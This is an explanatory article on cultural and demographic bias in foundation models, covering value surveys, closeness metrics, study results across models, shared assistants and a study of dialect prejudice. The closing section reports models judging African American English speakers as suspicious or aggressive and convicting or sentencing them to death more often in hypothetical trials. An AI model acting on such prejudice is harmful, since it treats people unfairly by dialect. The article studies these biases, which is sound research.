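# Cultural and demographic bias in foundation models and its effects on people who share them

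## Training data, values and shared AI systems

A foundation model has cultural or demographic bias when its answers tend to reflect the values, customs and opinions of some populations more closely than those of others. A chatbot's advice on marriage, or on how to address a manager, may seem ordinary to a reader in Toronto but odd to one in Karachi. Researchers have mostly studied this bias by giving models survey questions or by observing one person working with a model. Companies now offer the same models to groups, such as friends planning a trip, colleagues writing a report together, or officials sorting thousands of replies from the public. When the members of a group come from different cultures, the model's bias may make it suit some of them better than others.

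### Foundation models and their training

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) coined the term "foundation model" for any model that developers train on broad data and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some foundation models also handle images or speech, but research on cultural bias deals mostly with language.

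Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict missing or following words in a very large collection of text, most of it in English. Nobody has to label the text because it already contains the right answers, which is why the collection can be so large. The model also picks up cultural content this way. For example, the likely endings to "The bride's parents paid for" depend on whose weddings the collection mostly describes.

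After pretraining, preference tuning pushes the model toward answers that raters like. *A Survey on Human-AI Collaboration with Large Foundation Models* (Vats, Nizam and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence, in which the pretrained model produces candidate answers and human raters compare them. A second model learns to predict the raters' choices, and developers then adjust the first model so that its answers score well with the second. Some methods omit the second model or replace human judgements with critiques based on written rules. Raters have their own sense of what counts as polite, balanced or helpful, so one population's habits can enter at this stage too.

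Most companies that build AI products adapt an existing foundation model instead of training their own. Bommasani and colleagues warned that every adapted system inherits the defects of the underlying model. A meeting assistant and a homework tutor from different firms, if built on the same model, can therefore start with the same cultural bias, though later tuning may weaken or strengthen it.

### Culture, values, norms and opinions

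*The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) treats a difference between populations as cultural when people pass it on socially, as opposed to when it comes from the environment or from genes. Culture in this sense covers the beliefs, priorities and habits that people learn from those around them. It includes values, norms and opinions, which are easily confused.

Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to write to the boss and request a week off for a cousin's wedding. A value is a broad priority that guides many choices, such as putting family before deadlines or deferring to seniority. A norm is a shared expectation about conduct in a particular situation, such as using the boss's title, giving the reason, and asking for the week instead of announcing it. An opinion is a judgement on a specific matter, such as whether the firm's leave allowance is too small.

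Two colleagues may agree about the leave allowance and care equally about their families, yet write very different messages about being away. One has learned that "I'll be away from Monday, Tom is covering" is considerate because it is short, while the other has learned that it is rude. If an assistant rewrites the second colleague's draft in the first colleague's style, it replaces a norm without changing any opinion, so a questionnaire about values would not detect the change. Researchers can therefore use survey answers to learn something about the values and opinions in a model's output, but norms appear mainly in what the model writes or advises.

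Most studies use country as a proxy for culture, which is convenient because surveys sample by country. But it is crude, because a country contains several cultures and many people belong to more than one.

### WEIRD populations and value surveys

Psychologists encountered the problem of narrow data sources before AI researchers did. Henrich and colleagues used the acronym WEIRD for people from Western, Educated, Industrialised, Rich and Democratic societies, who supplied nearly all of their field's evidence. They cite an analysis of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, in which 68% of subjects came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries, which hold about 12% of the world's population. Many subjects were students, and by the same figures, a randomly chosen American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take part in a study as a randomly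 chosen person from outside the West.

Narrow samples can mislead because people in different societies often respond differently. The comparative studies that Henrich and colleagues reviewed showed wide variation in areas as different as visual illusions, cooperation and moral reasoning, and WEIRD subjects were often the outliers. The review deliberately left out personal values because researchers already expected those to vary between societies, so it gives no direct evidence that WEIRD people hold unusual values. AI researchers adopted the term "WEIRD" and share the reviewers' concern about generalising from a small part of humanity.

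Medin and Bennis objected that WEIRD subjects may look like outliers partly because of who designed the tests. Psychologists built their procedures around WEIRD subjects, knowing what those subjects found important, and then used the same procedures elsewhere. Medin and Bennis argued that if the discipline had started with Chinese rice farmers studying their own community, the rice farmers would now look extreme.

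The main evidence on values comes from surveys in which interviewers ask national samples about their beliefs and priorities. The World Values Survey is the largest academic one, with more than 450,000 respondents in 120 countries since 1981, according to *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world* (Policy Institute at King's). It pools data on shared questions with the European Values Study, and the joint data for 2017 to 2022 cover more than 156,000 people in 92 countries or regions. A new wave started in January 2024 and runs through 2026 (Center for Political Studies, *WVS World Values Survey*), so the last complete round of human answers is several years old.

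One card in the World Values Survey (2012) questionnaire lists eleven qualities that children can learn at home, including independence, thrift, imagination, religious faith and obedience, and respondents pick up to five. They also say how happy they are, whether they have signed a petition or might do so, whether homosexuality can ever be justified, and whether they think most people can be trusted.

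The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed survey answers into a map of the world's societies. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) explains that one axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression values. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Inglehart's values* lists the items behind each axis. Questions about happiness, petitions, homosexuality and trust contribute to the survival and self-expression axis. The other axis draws on a question about which qualities are important in children, where a respondent who names obedience and religious faith, but not independence and determination, moves toward the traditional end.

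A researcher can give a language model the same questions and place it on the same map. Medin and Bennis's objection also applies here, at least in part, because the designers' choice of questions limits the differences they can find between countries or models. Translation also makes the answers somewhat less comparable, since the Spanish card offers "generosity" as a quality for children where the English one offers "unselfishness".

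### Where several people share one assistant

A shared assistant is one AI system that serves several people in the same conversation, document or decision. Developers built ordinary chat products for one user at a time; Cat Wu, a head of product at Anthropic, described them to Fortune (2026) as "very single-player". Shared versions have multiplied since late 2025, though not all have lasted.

Group chats are the clearest example of people sharing an AI system. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) described a conversation with ChatGPT to which up to twenty people could be invited by link, for example to choose a restaurant or to settle a friendly debate with "an impartial referee". A culturally biased referee would not be impartial in a debate about who should pay for dinner. The pilot was short, and nobody has been able to start or join a group chat since 9 July 2026, according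 to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, although the company still wants ChatGPT to become more collaborative.

Other companies also offer AI systems that groups can share. WhatsApp offers Meta AI inside group chats, where it can summarise unread messages or look for a restaurant that everyone will accept. In October 2025, Microsoft launched Copilot Groups, in which up to 32 people share an assistant that proposes options and tallies votes (Microsoft, 2025). It also has a workplace preview in which Copilot joins a Teams group chat as a member. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes a beta version for the work-chat program Slack, in which one Claude deals with everyone in a channel and builds a memory of the channel's work. If administrators allow it, Claude also follows up on neglected tasks without being asked.

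In co-written documents, the assistant works directly on the group's text. In April, Google (2026) added a function to Google Docs that keeps tone and style consistent across any number of writers. In July, Google (2026) added tools with which Gemini summarises co-authors' comments, identifies unresolved issues and rewrites passages in response to feedback. These features are useful to a busy team, but they also let the assistant decide how the text should sound and how to interpret an objection, decisions co-authors used to negotiate among themselves.

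Meeting assistants do something similar with speech. Microsoft's Facilitator, in Teams, takes shared notes that participants can edit, summarises decisions and open questions, and keeps the meeting on agenda and on time. A preview version also works in physical meeting rooms, where Microsoft describes it as "the group's assistant".

Public consultations are the largest setting, and the people who reply to them do not use the AI tool themselves. The UK government built a system, Consult, that sorts replies into themes. The government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult processed more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups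 agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison overstates Consult's advantage, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching one. The gap is smaller on a standard agreement score with a maximum of 1, where Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups and the groups scored 0.74 against each other.

These are all overall figures, and a tool can do well overall while sorting one small community's replies badly. An earlier test on a Scottish consultation gives some reason to check for this problem. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, from a government unit called the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, reports that reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of responses and that their corrections clustered on a few themes. In September 2026 the Incubator was trying Consult on a small number of live consultations and planned a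 wider release for 2027. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* covers a second British system that does the same job.

### Marginalisation

"Marginalisation" can cover almost any disadvantage. Studies can test for it more easily if they define it as a measurable loss to a group in quality of service, voice, or influence on the result.

Quality of service is how well the system works for a person, which depends most obviously on language. In July 2026, Google (2026) listed 19 languages for its new Gemini writing features in Docs, but not Hindi or Arabic. Facilitator also works only in the languages that Microsoft lists. Service in fluent English can still be poor when the advice suits a family or an office unlike the person's own.

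A person has voice in a discussion if they can take part and their contributions reach the others in recognisable form. A summary that turns a firm religious objection into "some concerns about timing" takes voice away from the person who objected. Access rules also affect voice. In Teams group chats, Microsoft lets members without a Copilot licence read the assistant's answers but not ask it questions. That restriction is based on payment rather than culture, but it shows that members of the same chat can have unequal access to an assistant they all see.

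Influence is whether a person's view affects the result. Someone may speak at length and appear accurately in the notes, yet have no influence because the assistant's first draft had already settled the plan. Influence is the hardest of the three to measure, because losing a fair vote does not mean that a minority has been marginalised. The useful comparison is between the group's actual decision and what the same people would have decided without the assistant, or with a differently tuned one.

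### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting shared assistants to marginalise people from less represented cultures rests on four premises:

1. Foundation models lean toward the values and norms of a narrow set of populations.
2. The lean appears in ordinary use, and not only when a researcher puts survey questions to the model.
3. It changes what users write or decide.
4. When several people share one system, the cost falls mainly on those whose values the model represents least.

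Critics often use "North American" as shorthand for the favoured population in the first premise. The measured bias is often also in favour of other English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe, but the argument works the same way whichever of these populations are included.

The second premise needs separate evidence, because a model might answer a multiple-choice question about obedience as a typical Swede would and still write a leave request that suits an office in Lagos. The reverse is also possible.

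One objection to the third point is that users are free to ignore or edit what they get, but that freedom may not help much. Vats and colleagues conclude from their review that human oversight, which should reduce bias, often reinforces it, because people tend to defer to automated output and welcome whatever confirms their beliefs. However, the biases in the studies they discuss are mostly stereotypes about gender and occupation, so extending their conclusion to cultural bias is an inference.

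The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which has the least direct support. One plausible mechanism is that a member who shares the model's defaults gets a draft that needs little work, while a member who doesn't has to object, explain why and ask for a change. Alone with a chatbot, that person could reword the request. In a WhatsApp group, as WABetaInfo points out, everyone sees the question to Meta AI and the answer, so that person has to correct it in front of friends.

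But a shared assistant might also help the same person. It can polish their English if it is their third language, or bring up a comment of theirs that louder colleagues overlooked. Experiments could show which effect is larger, but few have put a culturally mixed group together with one assistant. Most of the evidence comes from people who worked alone, and some comes from groups with another kind of minority. If an assistant makes people in one country write more like Americans when they work alone, that supports the third premise. It supports the fourth only if we also assume that the effect persists when colleagues are in the same document, some of whom may share the model's defaults and some of whom may push back.

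## Which countries' values language models come closest to

The most tested of the four premises is the first, that foundation models lean toward a narrow set of populations. Researchers usually give a model questions from a value survey and compute a closeness score for how similar its answers are to those of people in each country. Some researchers doubt that a survey designed for people can measure a model's values, but the scores at least show which populations' answers the model's resemble.

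Most studies measure closeness either by comparing models' and countries' answers one question at a time or by placing models and countries on the Inglehart-Welzel map.

### Comparing answers one question at a time

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built a collection of 2,556 multiple-choice questions called GlobalOpinionQA. They took 2,203 from international surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 353 from the World Values Survey. One question asks whether men make better business executives than women, and another whether employers should favour citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce.

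A country's answer to such a question is a set of percentages, one for each option. A model also has percentages, because it gives every option a probability before it picks one. Durmus and colleagues defined closeness as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two sets. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 90% and "no" 10% (90/10), while a country's respondents divide 80/20. The calculation has four steps:

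1. Average the two distributions, which gives 85/15.
2. Measure how far each distribution is from that average. For each option, divide its probability by the average's probability, take the base-2 logarithm, and multiply by the option's own probability. Then add up the options. For the model, this is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.85) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.15), or about 0.016. The same sum for the country gives 0.013.
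3. Take the mean of the two results, about 0.014, and then its square root, 0.12. This is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.
4. Subtract the distance from 1, which gives a closeness of 0.88.

The same model scores only about 0.46 against a country whose respondents split 30/70. A country's overall score is the average over all the questions its respondents answered.

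A model can score badly by being too certain, even if its most likely answer is also the majority's. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. In the surveys, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy. If every other answer counts as a vote for democracy, the model's closeness on this question is about 0.22 for Russia and 0.55 for the United States, where opinion was much less one-sided than the model's answer.

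The Jensen-Shannon distance also ignores the order of the options. A model that always answers "strongly agree" is as far from a country where everyone says "agree" as from one where everyone says "strongly disagree". Several later studies therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other.

### Placing models on the cultural map

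The cultural map reduces ten survey items to two coordinates, so readers can see which countries a model is near. On the horizontal axis, people at the survival end prioritize economic and physical security, while people at the self-expression end put more weight on tolerance, participation and quality of life. This axis uses the questions described earlier and one that asks respondents to choose the two most important of four national goals.

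Besides the question about children's qualities, other answers also move respondents toward the traditional end of the vertical axis. They move that way if God is important in their lives, they are very proud of their nationality, they want more respect for authority, or they think abortion is never justifiable.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, rebuilt the map from the joint data of the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. They first standardised each answer by subtracting the average human answer and dividing by the standard deviation, so that a ten-point scale would not outweigh a two-point one. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combinations of answers on which people differ most. The two strongest combinations, PC1 and PC2, became the axes after a final rescaling:

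x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A country's position is the average of its respondents' coordinates. To place a model, Tao and colleagues standardised its ten answers with the human averages and applied the weights they had calculated from the human data. They measured how closely a model matched a country by the straight-line distance between the two positions.

The map's two axes account for only 39% of the variation in people's answers to the ten questions, so a model and a country can be close together on the map and still differ a good deal in their answers.

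### The first results

Durmus and colleagues tested a single model, made by Anthropic. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, compared the answers OpenAI's GPT gave to World Values Survey questions with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. They asked GPT each question 1,000 times and analysed the 262 variables that remained after data cleaning. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. They were farthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

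GPT's answers tended to be less similar to people's answers in countries culturally more distant from the United States. The measure of similarity was the correlation between GPT's answers and a country's average human answers. Across the 49 countries covered by a published index of cultural distance from the United States, the correlation between similarity and distance was −0.70, where −1 would be a perfect negative linear relationship.

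Atari and colleagues found a similar lean in a word-pairing task that doesn't involve opinions. Given the words "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", a person may pair hair with beard, because they are the same kind of thing, or hair with shampoo, because one is used on the other. People in WEIRD societies tend to pair by category, as in the first case. GPT's choices across 20 such sets were closest to those of people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

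The study by Tao and colleagues covered 107 countries and territories and five OpenAI models released between May 2020 and May 2024. The researchers told each model to answer as "an average human being", then varied the phrase, using wording such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen", and averaged the results. GPT-3 went out of service before they could try the variations. The table gives the nearest and farthest country for the other four models, with the distance on the map in brackets.

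| Model | Nearest country | Farthest country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Sweden (0.24) | Jordan (5.14) |
| GPT-4 | Australia (0.86) | Jordan (4.19) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Netherlands (0.21) | Jordan (4.34) |
| GPT-4o | Finland (0.20) | Jordan (4.10) |

All five models leaned toward self-expression values, and they differed more on the traditional-secular axis. Libya, Tunisia, Ghana and Moldova were among the countries whose values were furthest from the models'. These distances cannot show whether the lean is unfair, since human-rights principles might also support a tolerant answer.

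### How American the lean is

"American values" describes some of these results better than others. On the map, the United States was not among the three nearest countries for any of the four models in the table. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) points out that Australia and the Nordic countries are toward the self-expression end, while the United States is closer to the survival side. A model can therefore score further toward self-expression than the United States and be placed near Finland.

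Two of Atari and colleagues' results also fit poorly with the reading that GPT's values are American. Uruguay appears beside the United States, and GPT's closeness to a country correlated more strongly with national income per person (0.85) than with cultural distance from the United States. GPT was also an outlier on some of the patterns that distinguish countries from one another, so even its nearest neighbours did not match it perfectly.

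Rich countries also tend to be Western, educated, industrialized and democratic (WEIRD), which makes it hard to know which of these characteristics best predicts how close a country's values are to a model's. Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Values Prevail?*, tried to separate the five by scoring 64 countries and territories on each. They gave an OpenAI model 47 questions about social values and attitudes, and measured its closeness to each country or territory with the Wasserstein distance. Each characteristic predicted closeness on its own, but only "Rich" and "Western" still did when they considered all five together. "Rich" was the stronger predictor, and "Western" only just met the usual threshold for statistical significance.

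Qi and colleagues also sorted the countries into four clusters, two of which the model represented fairly well. One contained English-speaking countries and parts of Western Europe and Latin America, and the other contained Russia and the major East Asian societies. Researchers who use Japan or China to stand for the whole non-Western world may therefore miss the populations that models represent worst.

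However, the clusters come from answers the model gave when told to act as a person from each country. They show how well it could imitate Russians or Koreans on request, which is different from resembling them by default. This problem affects the finding about wealth less, because closeness also rose with income when the prompt named no country. Both findings come from one old model, GPT-3.5 Instruct. Qi and colleagues chose it because newer models such as GPT-4 refused more questions and gave extreme probabilities that were hard to compare with human percentages.

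### Newer models

The most recent evidence on the map comes from *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026), which tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each model was asked to estimate how "a population of adults" would split across each question's answer options. Because this wording names no country, the answers reveal the model's cultural default, the culture it assumes when the user names none.

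The models' defaults were well away from the centre of the map. On Daryani and colleagues' version, which has a smaller scale than Tao and colleagues', countries are on average 0.40 units from the centre. The models' defaults were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from the countries' real positions, so a model that always answered with the centre would have been closer.

Daryani and colleagues asked each model the same questions about 40 named countries to see which ones its default answers resembled. The table lists the three countries for which each model's answers differed least from its defaults.

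| Model | Countries nearest to its default |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Argentina, Uruguay, Taiwan |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Uruguay, United States, Argentina |
| GPT-5.5 | Argentina, Uruguay, United States |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Taiwan, Singapore, United States |

The United States ranks near the top for three of the models but first for none, and it is outside Claude's top five. These rankings compare each model's default with its own portrayal of each country, and some of those portrayals were poor. Taiwan was among the four countries that the models placed least accurately, so Qwen's default is closer to its portrayal of Taiwan than to the values of Taiwanese people.

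The two studies are too different to show that models have moved from Scandinavia to South America since 2024. Daryani and colleagues' sample had no Nordic countries, but that is probably not the whole explanation, because it included Germany, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and none of these came in any model's top five. The wording of the prompts may also matter. Tao and colleagues told the model to answer as a person, while Daryani and colleagues asked it to estimate how a population would answer. A model might give tolerant answers when answering as a person and still estimate that many adults are less tolerant.

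In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) asked another four models 101 questions based on the World Values Survey. They compared each model's plain English answers with those of people in 13 groups, such as Hindi speakers in India and Arabic speakers in Jordan. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap was about 0.31 for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B, which is from the Chinese company Alibaba. It was about 0.34 for GPT-5.4 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

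These gaps are more useful for comparing models than for judging how far any model's answers are from people's. Wedgwood and colleagues compared a single answer from the model with the full spread of human answers, so some gap is inevitable. If 60% of a country says yes, even the best single answer leaves a gap of 0.4.

### Models made in China

*Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) found that Western models prioritised individualistic values such as "Autonomy", while Chinese models favoured "Harmony" and other values that concern relationships. This fits the idea that models take on the values of the country that made them, which would put Chinese models closest to China. However, this is a four-page workshop paper, and other studies show a less clear pattern.

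Several of those studies use the dimensions of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, who scored countries on traits such as individualism and power distance (how far people accept unequal authority). *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) compared American and Chinese models on these dimensions, using each model's "native" language. Qwen was close to Chinese values on all of them. DeepSeek, the other Chinese model, had a low power-distance score similar to those of the American models, and also departed from Chinese values on other dimensions.

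*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) found that with English prompts that named no country, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was slightly closer to American values than GPT-5 was. All six models in the study were closer to the United States than to China. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) tested eight leading models, two of them Chinese, and none closely matched China's values.

However, *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) reports that Masoud and colleagues found GPT-4's answers to a Hofstede questionnaire matched Chinese values better than American or Arab ones. An American model can therefore appear closer to Chinese values on one questionnaire and to Australian values on another, which is a reason to distrust any ranking based on only one.

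*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) tested twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers against the cultural map. Ten answered enough questions to be placed on it, all on the self-expression side. Two Chinese models, Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-6B, had horizontal coordinates of 3.38 and 3.28, close to GPT-4o's 3.66. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much less extreme, at 1.28. On the vertical axis, the models ranged from −1.72 for GPT-4o-mini to 3.96 for Qwen2.5-3B.

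Changing the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units, so the exact coordinates deserve little weight. The models' agreement on which side of the map they fall is more convincing because it covers models from several countries, although many of them were small or old. The only model aimed at Arabic speakers, AceGPT-7B, was one of the two that refused too many questions, so the sample can't show whether a model built for the region farthest from the usual defaults would be closer to that region's values.

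### Differences between countries

A closeness score compares a model with one country at a time. *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) instead examines whether a model preserves the differences between countries when people use it in their own languages. Suppose people in one country rate the justifiability of divorce at 8 on average on a ten-point scale, and people in another rate it at 3. If the model answers 7 in the first country's language and 6 in the second's, it has reduced a five-point gap to one point.

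The researchers gave gpt-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, 13 questions about whether actions such as tax evasion, abortion or political violence can be justified. They asked each question ten times in each language that interviewers had used for the surveys. For countries with several survey languages, they weighted the answers by each language's share of the interviews. In Canada's score, for example, the English answers counted for 77% and the French answers for 23%.

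The model's answers varied by language but still best matched those of people in English-speaking and Western European countries. The model also reduced the differences between WEIRD countries and the rest of the world, while differences within each of these two groups stayed about the same or grew slightly.

The effect depended on the subject. Vicario and colleagues divided the questions into four groups:

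- **Civic rules:** On bribery, tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging, the model condemned the behaviour almost everywhere, more strictly than people do. This is a departure from human opinion in general more than a lean toward the West.
- **Personal morality:** On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers in all languages clustered around the range typical of WEIRD countries. These questions account for most of the overall shrinkage.
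- **Public order:** On the death penalty, suicide and prostitution, its answers differed from local opinion in a more consistent direction outside the WEIRD countries than within them.
- **Political violence:** Here the differences between countries grew. People nearly everywhere reject political violence, but the model's answers varied widely from one language to another.

The result on personal morality matters most for the argument about marginalisation, because families and colleagues from different cultures are likely to disagree about these subjects. It suggests that users cannot rely on writing in the local language to get locally typical views. But the evidence comes from one small model of the GPT-4 generation. The method also produces only one set of answers per language, so Mexico and Argentina, where all the interviews were in Spanish, receive the same scores however much their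 people differ.

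## Which groups within a country are missing

National closeness scores treat each country as a single population. Suppose half of a country's people rate how justifiable divorce is at 9 on a ten-point scale, and the other half, who are mostly religious, rate it at 3. A model that answers 6 matches the national average but is three points away from every person's answer.

Demographic bias is a model's tendency to give answers that resemble those of some groups within a population more than others, where the groups may differ in age, income, education, religion or race. It overlaps with cultural bias, since people learn religious beliefs and ways of speaking from those around them, but a model can have one without the other. For example, a 75-year-old widow and her grandson may share a culture and still disagree about immigration. If a developer moves a model closer to Kenya's average answers,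 poor or elderly Kenyans may notice no improvement.

The size and direction of these divisions vary by country and subject. According to *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026), which covers 155 countries, people over 65 are typically 0.25 standard deviations more conservative on social issues than people under 30. On whether religion should have authority in government, the typical gap between religious and non-religious people is 0.52 standard deviations, though only 27 countries had enough data. In 36 of 39 sub-Saharan African countries, graduates are more hostile to elites than people with only primary schooling, while in 33 of 44 European and Central Asian countries they are less hostile. A model that favors the views of educated people would therefore lean in different political directions in the two regions.

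### OpinionQA

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of 60 groups of Americans. Its dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew polls, on subjects from guns to privacy. Pew records respondents' age, income, religion and other characteristics, so the researchers could calculate what share of each group chose each answer. They gave the models the questions without any information about a user and recorded the probability of each lettered option. They dropped the "refused" option and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%.

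Most of the questions have ordered options, so Santurkar and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, W. For a question with N options, the formula is:

closeness = 1 − W / (N − 1)

The largest possible distance is N − 1, because probability can move at most from the first option to the last.

Take a question with four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and a model that always picks the first.

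- **A group that splits evenly, 25% on each option:** To turn the model's answer into the group's, a quarter of the probability must move one step, a quarter two steps and a quarter three steps. The distance is 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 1.5, and the closeness is 1 − 1.5/3 = 0.5.
- **A group that splits 70/10/10/10:** The distance is 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 3) = 0.6, and the closeness is 1 − 0.6/3 = 0.8.

A model that gave the four options equal probability would score 1 with the first group and 0.7 with the second. A model can therefore score well with a divided group without having learned anything about it. This may be why ada, the smallest of the nine models, had the highest score with most groups.

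The table compares davinci, an OpenAI model that had only been through pretraining, with text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model with preference tuning.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Did not finish high school | 0.801 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduate education | 0.775 | 0.716 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
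| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.795 | 0.700 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.770 | 0.698 |
| Worships more than once a week | 0.784 | 0.689 |
| Never attends worship | 0.782 | 0.700 |

The pretrained model was closer to poorer and less educated Americans, and the tuned model was closer to richer and more educated ones. Few of the raters OpenAI described in an earlier paper were over 65. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has since shown in controlled experiments that post-training can amplify an imbalance of group opinions in its data.

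Santurkar and colleagues named people over 65, widowed people, Mormons and frequent worshippers as groups that all nine models matched poorly. Some of these gaps were tiny. For example, text-davinci-003's scores for the oldest and youngest Americans differed by only 0.002. Davinci also matched Mormons (0.769) better than atheists (0.759) or Orthodox Christians (0.752).

The tuned model also scored lower than davinci for every group in the table, including the groups it matched best, probably because its probabilities were too concentrated. It usually put more than 99% on one option, and it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

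### What newer models show

The age gap has persisted in newer models, but the earlier income gap has not persisted in the United States. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) gives scores out of 100 for five newer models. The average score was 82.7 for people over 65 and 85.1 for people under 30. Most of that difference came from Mistral Large and the small model OLMo 2, while for Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.2 it was less than half a point. The average score was 84.9 for people earning under $30,000 and 82.3 for those earning $100,000 or more, and all five models scored higher for the lower-income group.

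European evidence on income suggests the opposite. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They asked each model 47 questions from the European Social Survey, 20 times each, and kept its most frequent answer to each question. They then scored each respondent separately, dividing the difference between the person's answer and the model's by the number of options and subtracting the result from 1.

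The models matched people better if they were richer, more educated or less religious. The gap in match scores was 0.0385 between those most and least comfortable with their household income, and 0.051 between Protestants and Muslims. Muslims were the lowest-scoring group, 0.035 below average. Age had no consistent effect, because some models matched younger people better and others older people. People living on farms or in the countryside scored higher than city dwellers.

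The American and European studies used different questions and measures, so the disagreement about income may not reflect a real difference between the continents. The European gaps are also small compared with the differences between models, whose average scores ran from 0.581 to 0.745. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, but it tended to choose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer.

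Wightman and colleagues also tested whether demographics explained the differences between countries. Sweden, for instance, might score well just because it has many educated and secular people. When the researchers reweighted the respondents to give every country roughly the same demographic mix, the gaps between countries hardly changed. Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model, and the 15 demographic traits together explained a similar amount. Using both improved the predictions substantially, so neither kind of bias fully explains the other.

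However, the balance depended on the questions. Country mattered much less for most models on 21 questions about personal values, such as how much a respondent resembles someone who cares about tradition. Questions about current issues may partly measure a country's politics and news coverage.

### Prejudice triggered by dialect

A model can match a group's opinions and still be prejudiced against its members. In OpinionQA, text-davinci-003 scored 0.701 for how well it matched the opinions of Black Americans and 0.698 for White Americans, a difference too small to suggest a problem. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) found prejudice by changing the dialect of the text given to models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

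Hofmann and colleagues took their method from sociolinguistics, where researchers play recordings in two dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers. They used tweets in African American English and in standard American English. For 2,019 of the tweets they had translations, so that only the dialect differed. For example, "I be so happy when I wake up" became "I am so happy when I wake up". Without mentioning race, they prompted the models to describe the person who had written the tweet, and compared how probable each adjective was after the two versions.

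The adjectives that GPT-4 linked most strongly with African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, the top adjectives were all positive, among them "intelligent" and "ambitious". Preference tuning may explain the contrast. GPT-3.5 gave much more favourable answers to the direct questions than GPT-3, its untuned predecessor, but the researchers found no clear change in the stereotypes it linked with the dialect. A developer who tests a model only with prompts that name a race could therefore wrongly conclude that tuning had solved the problem.

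The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, they convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the defendant was already guilty of first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for dialect speakers and 22.8% for standard English speakers. The models judged each defendant on a single tweet, which no court would do, so these figures are evidence of prejudice but don't predict the outcomes of real trials.

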